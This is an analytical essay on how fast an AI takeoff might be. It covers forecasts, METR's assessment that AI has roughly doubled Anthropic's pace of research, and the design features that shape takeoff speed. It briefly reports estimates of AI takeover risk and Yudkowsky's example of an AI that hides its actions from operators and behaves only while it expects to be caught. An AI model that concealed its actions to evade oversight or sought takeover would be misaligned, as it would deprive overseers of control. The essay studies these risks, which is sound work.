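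The science-fiction writer and futurist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he draws on the model of Cunningham and colleagues and concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, each index point in their model adds only 1.5 to 3 percent, and AI has raised total research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points. Someone who heavily discounts the engineers' reports could reasonably reach that conclusion.

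Naam also argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He still expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. His post appeared in September 2026, before the evaluation organisation METR reported that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. METR's report makes it harder to argue that the feedback loop is very weak, though the doubling could be a one-off speed-up.

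### An acceleration in some abilities only

All these calculations treat capability as one quantity, although progress might accelerate in only a few abilities. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, the ability to find better algorithms and the only kind that feeds back into the loop, from broad capability, which makes AI useful in the rest of the economy.

Broad capability will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving it about as much as they do now. They might not, for instance if messy practical work requires data that no algorithm can replace. So far the capabilities index has risen fairly steadily as effective compute has grown, which is some evidence that the link between the two holds. But the index is made up of results from benchmarks, which favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration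 is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a forum post, estimates how much a single lagging skill could slow a takeoff. It adapts a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, and divides a researcher's judgment into two skills. One is predicting which small-scale results will hold up at full scale, which a company can check by running the larger experiment. The other is recognising whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model has AI surpassing top experts at virtually every task in June 2027. If the skill that is harder to check improves at a sixth of that speed, the date moves twenty months later, to February 2029. The one-sixth figure is an assumption.

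The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks narrow ability may be enough. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he notes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours but showed little sign that it could ask deep new questions. That is a limitation in mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs. But AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter, and they can find out by trying it. Patel adds that deep learning has needed little new theory. A researcher he knows argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas that already existed.

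This is a good argument for a fast start, but a less convincing one for a fast takeoff overall, because an AI company also has to decide which scores are worth improving. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 15 of the 25 researchers interviewed distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

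### Forecasts and the people behind them

The forecasts that follow combine data like these with personal judgment, and many changed sharply in November 2026. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its original takeoff forecast, published with AI 2027, estimated that going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would take about 0.3 years. That forecast relied less on estimates of *r* than Davidson and Houlden do. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that their simulation gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the AI 2027 scenario. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for the automation of coding by several years.

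Less than a year later, METR's report led the group to reverse course. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point where a company would rather keep its AI researchers and no people than the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happen in 2027, they would be months apart at most.

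They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgment about experiments in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff's self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in the productivity gain per index point | July or December 2027 |
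| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match the latest speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on the same few reports about one company. The group infers from METR's report that AI now speeds up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave this a probability below 4 percent. Keeping only the runs that match this speedup therefore means forecasting from the extreme tail of a model that has just been badly wrong. When the group also required the runs to match a slower pace in May 2026, the date moved later. Lifland and colleagues say they could not establish why the model had failed.

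Others moved in the same direction. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz is more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He suspects many forecasters are making up for having ignored what the companies had been saying for months.

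Christiano has long argued that takeoff is likely to be slow, but in an interview published on November 16, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers take no precautions that would slow them much. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. World output has come nowhere near doubling in the past four years, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output within a year, the takeoff would count as fast by his 2018 test.

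Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. One of his readers, who works with AI every day, objected that he saw no sign of this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness in ordinary jobs, as he had argued for a year and a half.

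In August 2025, according to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in general forecasting, gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that some AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting a different event, so the difference between his number and the earlier ones does not measure how far opinion moved.

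Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of these changes. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. Researchers brought up compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

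The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the counts are weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. The reasons people gave for the divide are more informative. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics said decades of broken promises had made their colleagues sceptical, and one said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being thought a crackpot. People who believe in rapid progress also tend to leave universities for the companies, and the companies need to impress investors. So neither group's confidence is a very good guide to the speed of takeoff.

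## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The companies' confidence is based partly on evidence that outsiders cannot see. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of it, and METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled. This finding is the closest anyone has come to measuring a progress multiplier, but the public cannot check most of the best evidence behind it.

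### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the work of a small team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until October 29, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

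Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it.

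METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. During this period, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

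### A doubled pace on one index

METR's main figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, explains that the index relies on item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. A common form of the theory is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(θ − *d*)))

where θ is a model's capability, *d* is a benchmark's difficulty, and *k* is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Researchers estimate all these values together, so they can place a model on the scale even if they have tested it on only some of the benchmarks.

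The method works badly when the benchmarks are too easy. If *k* is 1, raising a model's capability from equal to the benchmark's difficulty to one unit above it raises the score from 50 to 73 percent. Going from four units above to five raises the score only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent, so a few errors in the answer key could hide the difference. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to being this easy.

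METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the index | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same approach with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

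A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is probably too high, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The result also depends on unreleased models, since adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looks only at public models could still see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

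The figures describe tasks with clear goals and checkable answers. Progress on these tasks is likely to be faster than on work such as choosing a research direction or running a project with vague aims, because developers can train models by rewarding correct answers, and AI agents can easily tell whether a change to a training method has raised the score. METR is uncertain how far the doubling extends to broader abilities.

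METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. At a pace of 1.9, that is about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster and so cannot explain the change, but it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" there.

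### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers far more than twice as fast. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps, each with its own assumption.

Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency, and assumes that training compute is still growing at its earlier rate. Software then has to supply all the extra growth. If it supplied a fraction *f* of growth before, it now has to improve 1 + 1/*f* times as fast, which is 3 times if *f* was a half and 2.5 times if it was two thirds. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

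Next, she assumes that software progress depends equally on research labour (*L*) and compute for experiments (*E*), as *L*^0.5 × *E*^0.5, and that compute for experiments has also kept to its trend. Labour then has to rise by 4 to 9 times, the square of the software speed-up.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, AI has to be speeding up labour about tenfold, though she says that substantially more or less is plausible.

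Tenfold here means that every researcher could do everything ten times as fast, including reading and talking to colleagues. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration. It differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate one another's work. At fourfold, a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but staff who work four times as fast.

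The squaring makes Cotra's answer very sensitive to the pace she starts from. If *f* was a half, her first two steps give these results:

| Overall pace | Software progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.8 times as fast | 3.2 times as fast |
| 1.7 | 2.4 times as fast | 5.8 times as fast |
| 2 | 3 times as fast | 9 times as fast |

The fraction *f* may be higher than a half. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If *f* is 0.8, doubling the pace requires software to improve only 2.25 times as fast and labour to be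 about 5 times as fast. Kaplan's account therefore weakens Cotra's inference a little. It also strengthens the case that software could keep accelerating without much larger training runs, though Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### Is tenfold believable?

Cotra notes that her estimate fits reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models now make them about 12 times as fast. But that figure comes from informal Slack polls, in which people reacted with an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work. METR regards the polls as very loose evidence.

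*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) tests such figures by working out what people would give up to keep their AI. If AI made every researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its compute for experiments, before it gave up frontier models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was about 40 percent of headcount or 30 percent of the team's compute. By the same reasoning, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

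The two companies' figures are not directly comparable because OpenAI asked about the advantage of frontier models over GPT-5.2, an older model, so the answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. The gap between the figures may also reflect a real difference between the companies. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be higher than 1.3, but not by much. The headcount question seems more trustworthy than the polls because it makes people consider all their work, not just the tasks that went unusually well.

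Extra compute for experiments could explain part of the gap. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that it would be very odd for Anthropic to see its researchers become much more productive and not give them more compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If software supplied two thirds of earlier growth, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend raises the overall pace to 1.24 times its earlier rate with no additional help from AI. Labour then has to be 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double, compared with 5.3 times if experiment compute stays on trend.

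Tadepalli (2026) concludes in a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, that counting this compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This is partly a disagreement about what "due to AI" means, since AI may be the reason Anthropic wanted the compute. But it affects forecasts, because a company can move compute from other uses into experiments only until it has none left to move, whereas AI labour can keep growing as the software improves.

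The companies also publish figures on how much of the work AI does. AI writes over 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code and has also increased how much code each engineer produces. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts output per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times its earlier level, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

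All these numbers come from Anthropic and describe the parts of research that AI does best. Such gains can speed up overall progress by much less. *My picture of the present in AI*, an estimate from earlier in 2026, puts the speed-up of engineering at 1.6 but that of AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2, because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are one source of progress. Cotra follows nearly the same chain in the opposite direction.

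If AI help already decided which companies were ahead, those with the best internal models should be pulling away. But Tadepalli observes that Google DeepMind's public models have caught up since the spring, even though its results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like those METR describes at Anthropic. This is fairly good evidence against a very large speed-up, but it isn't decisive, because DeepMind may have made up for weaker AI help in other ways, and outsiders can't see how far apart the internal models are.

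None of these checks gives a precise figure. Together, they suggest that a tenfold speed-up of labour is too high an estimate. They don't contradict METR's doubled pace, but they suggest that more of the increase comes from compute than Cotra assumed.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a reason to care whether the pace is slightly below or slightly above double. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it will manage the risks of more capable models, defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and the acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI rather than to compute or other inputs.

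In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research, but thought the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The staff survey was small and coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before automating all of it.

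Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

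METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra believes Anthropic has already met it.

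METR's data cannot settle this, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes values well below and well above two. But the policy counts a doubled pace that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, and Anthropic is close to expecting one if it says it may imminently meet the threshold. The second condition is also easy to satisfy, since it requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI. Cotra's reading is therefore more natural. If a threshold is meant to give early warning, little should depend on the difference between 1.9 and 2.

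### What a doubled pace implies for takeoff

The present pace of AI research is evidence about the feedback loop that would drive a takeoff, but it is not a takeoff speed, because Anthropic's models are not yet general systems in the sense that would begin one. Before METR's assessment, many outsiders expected the loop to be weaker. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

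But an average over one year does not show whether the pace is still rising. If progress jumped to 1.9 times its old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, Anthropic would make 1.9 years of progress in each of the next two years. If the pace instead climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old rate during the first year, the average would again be 1.9, but if the climb continued, the second year would bring 3.7 years of progress. The two cases are hard to tell apart with only a handful of new models a year and an interval as wide as METR's.

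A similar jump has happened before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began growing about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering it. METR treats the following year and a half as having a single rate of progress. If that is right, the pace of progress nearly doubled once and then held steady. The current acceleration could also settle at a new steady rate, although the comparison is imperfect because AI plays a larger part this time.

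In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) judges the feedback loop's link from more capable models to more research labour to be much stronger than he had thought, because two years' worth of progress on the index seems to have produced much more labour. He considers the link from labour to total research effort only slightly stronger. Labour can evidently speed up progress without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, but compute could still cap the pace at several times today's. METR found no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several potential bottlenecks. Davidson also thinks that a given amount of research effort now produces a bit more progress than he had believed. Overall, he thinks self-sustaining acceleration is more likely than he did before,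 but writes that "it could still go either way".

If experiments supply half of research effort, Cotra's tenfold figure for labour would amount to about 3.2 times the effort, well short of the roughly tenfold gain that the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues requires over 16 index points. METR's evidence also does not show what would happen after AI had automated AI research. Tadepalli points out that people who expect a slow takeoff often think the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence requires data from other fields, and METR did not study that step.

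Three kinds of published data would help most:

1. How much training compute a company needs to reach a fixed level of performance, measured every few months over several years.
2. How much compute its researchers used for experiments in the same months, and how many researchers it had.
3. How much AI speeds up research labour, from trials in which some teams work without the newest models, or at least from questions about what people would give up to keep them.

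Economists could use these to estimate whether software progress kept accelerating after accounting for hiring and extra compute. It would be evidence for an *r* above 1 if each doubling of efficiency came sooner than the last, and evidence against it if progress jumped once and then levelled off.

Measurements of efficiency also have to state the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical algorithm that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in one of 10^25. A company that switched from the smaller size to the larger during the measurement period would record a big gain in software efficiency, although much of it would come from the extra compute.

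Companies probably have much of this information already, since METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic that it could not publish. In November OpenAI released a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. These curves are useful, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs. They also leave out reinforcement learning, which drove much of the 2024 acceleration. Benchmarks reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, but they are becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

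## How can the takeoff speed of an architecture be judged before it is built?

Researchers at least have data to argue about for language models. A path that nobody has yet followed as far as a general system has no benchmark trends or staff surveys, and economists can't estimate its *r*. But people who want to choose the slower path have to rank the paths while most are still plans, so they need features that they can identify early and that affect takeoff speed predictably.

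### Six features

Each feature in this table corresponds to a quantity in the growth model or to the generation time.

| Feature of the architecture | Quantity it affects | Takeoff tends to be faster when |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run one copy | Size of the first AI workforce (*L*) | a copy needs little compute |
| Time to train or update the system | Generation time (*T*ₙ) | updates take days, not months |
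| Need for large experiments | How much extra labour adds to research effort | small experiments give reliable answers |
| Distance from the limits of efficiency | How far *A* can rise before *r* falls | the first system is very wasteful |
| Dependence on special hardware | How quickly developers can add copies (*C*) | the system runs on ordinary chips |
| Share of ability in a short algorithm, as opposed to accumulated data | Size of single jumps (Δ*A*ₙ) | a few ideas supply most of the ability |

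A small prototype can show roughly how much compute a copy needs and how long an update takes, though both may change as the system grows. The design usually makes it obvious whether the system needs special hardware. If it runs on ordinary AI chips, its developer can copy it onto every chip the company owns or can rent, but if it needs a new kind of chip, the number of copies can grow only as fast as factories make those chips. It is much harder to estimate how far the system is from the limits of efficiency, because nobody has seen the best possible version to compare it with.

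The features of a single design may also point in different directions. Suppose one system updates itself every day and becomes 1 percent more efficient each time, while another takes three months to retrain and doubles its efficiency. Ord gives a formula that puts them on the same scale:

doubling time = *T*ₙ / log₂(*A*ₙ / *A*ₙ₋₁)

The daily updates double efficiency in about 70 days, and the retraining does so in about 91. If each daily update gained only half a percent, doubling would take 139 days and the retraining would be faster. Knowing that one design updates ninety times as often as the other is therefore not enough to tell which is faster.

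### How many copies the hardware can run

Compute per copy is the feature with the simplest arithmetic. Suppose a company has hardware that performs 10^21 operations a second. If one copy of a system needs 10^15 operations a second to work at human speed, the company can run a million copies. If a copy needs 10^19, it can run only a hundred. A hundred AI researchers would be a useful addition to a large AI company's staff, but a million would outnumber the staff many times over. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems like today's will be closer to the larger case, with companies able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones soon after AI can do all AI research.

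The workforce enters the growth equation as *L*^λ, so at λ = 0.5 a workforce 10,000 times as large makes progress only 100 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's middle value in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* was 0.3, which gives a factor of 16. Their low and high values, 0.15 and 0.6, give factors of 4 and 250. Even a factor of 4 is a large difference between two research paths, if the paths are otherwise alike and the copies equally able. The company might also be able to run fewer copies at a higher speed, which would avoid some of the duplication.

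The number of copies also depends on when somebody finds the algorithm. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a common argument that human-level AI would arrive before 2060 because hardware more powerful than the brain would soon be cheap and the software would follow within two decades. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises what Shulman and Sandberg thought would happen if the software took longer.

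If hardware is what holds AI back, researchers will build the first human-level system as soon as the largest computers they can afford are able to run it. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so at first an intelligence explosion can go only about as fast as hardware improves. If software is what holds AI back, hardware will keep improving long after it is good enough. This creates a hardware overhang, which is spare computing power that the missing algorithm can use as soon as someone discovers it. For example, if computing power doubles every two years, a company that could run a hundred copies today could run about 100,000 if the same algorithm arrived twenty years later. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

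An architecture therefore has no fixed takeoff speed. If people set a research path aside because its takeoff looks fast, and someone returns to it in twenty years, the takeoff will probably be even faster.

Sandberg's reasoning works less well for systems that need far more computation to train than to run. Suppose the company with 10^21 operations a second spends three months training a model on all its hardware, which takes about 8 × 10^27 operations. Even if the model is the largest the company can train, the same hardware is free when training ends, and if a copy needs 10^15 operations a second, the company can run a million of them. Language models are like this, so an early takeoff from them need not be soft. The argument fits better where running a single copy takes most of the computation.

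### Ten insights or thousands of small ones

A hardware overhang is most dangerous if the missing algorithm can arrive suddenly and more or less complete. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a long dispute, mainly about whether this can happen. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from 2008 and a live debate from 2011. Early on, Hanson listed conditions under which one competitor would pull far ahead of the rest. One was "lumpy design", in which quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones.

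Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. In 2011, after reading an encyclopedia of cognitive science, he guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights as large as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. He also argued that the design of the brain cannot be very long, because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, and has only about thirty thousand genes for the whole body. On this view, a small team working in a basement might, with the right ideas, build a system that could improve itself until it had outgrown the rest of the world.

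Hanson replied that a mind is powerful mainly because of what it contains. He compared it to New York, where the streets and subways are badly laid out. Few people would move to a better-planned city built in the desert, because a city's value comes mostly from its many people and the many specific things they do. He thought a mind likewise needs a great stock of knowledge, routines and strategies, which a better architecture would not supply. This also answers part of the argument from the genome, since genes describe a newborn's brain and not what an adult has learned.

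Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people should use computers to build better tools for building computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood decades early what productive software would look like, yet it did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that the team was not more productive because useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he later described intelligence as a collection of many tools, none of them fully general.

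The number of insights matters because it sets the size of each jump. Suppose that turning a weak system into a very strong one takes a millionfold gain in some measure of ability. If the gain comes from ten equally important insights, each multiplies ability by about 4, but if it comes from a thousand, each adds only about 1.4 percent and no single discovery would take anyone by surprise. Real insights differ in size, and Hanson expected a few large ones among many small. He doubted that the large ones would come often enough, or add up to enough, for a basement project to overtake the world.

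Yudkowsky's answer to the Engelbart example was that a project takes off when its output quickly becomes an input to the next round, and Engelbart's team could not use better software to enlarge or redesign their own brains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls the key quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in such a reactor causes the release of *k* more on average. The number of neutrons grows exponentially if *k* is above 1 and dies away if *k* is below 1.

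In Fermi's pile *k* was 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. They doubled that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of them came late, from the decay of fission products. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, they would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. The return is the same in both cases, but the generation time is different. Two AI architectures with the same return could also differ in speed because of their generation times.

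Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that the returns could be high. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger and better brains do not seem to have become drastically harder to evolve. He admits that this argument is heavily simplified. Hanson accepts that evolution leaves room for improvement, but he does not accept that improvements would therefore be quick to find. He says that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy does not mean you know how to make a car.

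### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's argument for gradual progress doesn't depend on how many insights intelligence requires. He argues that it is easier to work out how to do something slightly worse than to do it well, so somebody will probably build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. That earlier system would already transform the world. Financial incentives also favor building the weaker system first. If a developer can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable for somebody to raise half as much for a system that could do a large part of the same work.

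The human brain is the standard counterexample. Chimpanzees have most of the same biological machinery as people, but far less than a tenth of their effect on the planet. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. When a process optimises one thing, that thing tends to improve smoothly, while others can change abruptly. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve more smoothly for AI than it did for apes.

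In the written exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky grants that a slightly worse version usually exists but denies that it must come much earlier or have nearly as large an effect. In his examples, a small difference in design makes a very large difference in the result. An hour before Fermi's pile became critical, it was almost critical and produced very little. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing will behave, because it expects its operators to catch it otherwise, while one that can hide everything may not.

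They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Yudkowsky thought it showed that a modest amount of new technology can break a trend. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that rapid progress was possible in Go because people had previously invested so little in it.

If Christiano is right about Go, his argument is less reassuring about some research paths than others. Companies spend heavily on language models, and many of them would sell a slightly worse version of whatever comes next. A path that a few people pursue with little money is more like Go before DeepMind. Nobody may have built the weaker versions, and a large company that suddenly took an interest could skip several of them. The argument is also less reassuring if a partly finished system is useless, since nobody would pay for it. Anyone judging a path should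 therefore consider who is working on it and whether unfinished versions would be useful, as well as how the system would work.

### How the predictions compare with language models

When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated AI takeoff in 2008, they could not have known which architecture would succeed, so language models are a fair test of how well people can judge an architecture before it is built. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective written after the release of GPT-4, reviews their incidental predictions and concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall. The table draws mainly on its findings.

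| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives progress? | Algorithms, far more than compute | Cheaper hardware, which lets people use old methods more vigorously | Compute was central |
| Will AI projects come to share designs? | Not easily | Yes, as the technology matures | Most adopted neural networks, and mainly the transformer |
| Should people write an AI's knowledge by hand, as the Cyc project did? | No | It is promising | Systems that learn from data overtook Cyc |
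| Does an AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Much less, with the right architecture | Yes, a great deal | Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, but AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games |

The record is more disputed than the table shows. Commenters on the retrospective objected that language models still can't exchange what they know directly, and that developers mostly train new systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky would have expected. One commenter judged Yudkowsky clearly ahead on the generality of AI architectures and how soon AI would arrive, and Hanson just as clearly ahead on the importance of compute and large investments. Yudkowsky says that systems like GPT-3 turned out simpler and more general than even he had argued, but the retrospective found no clear prediction of simple, general systems in the debate.

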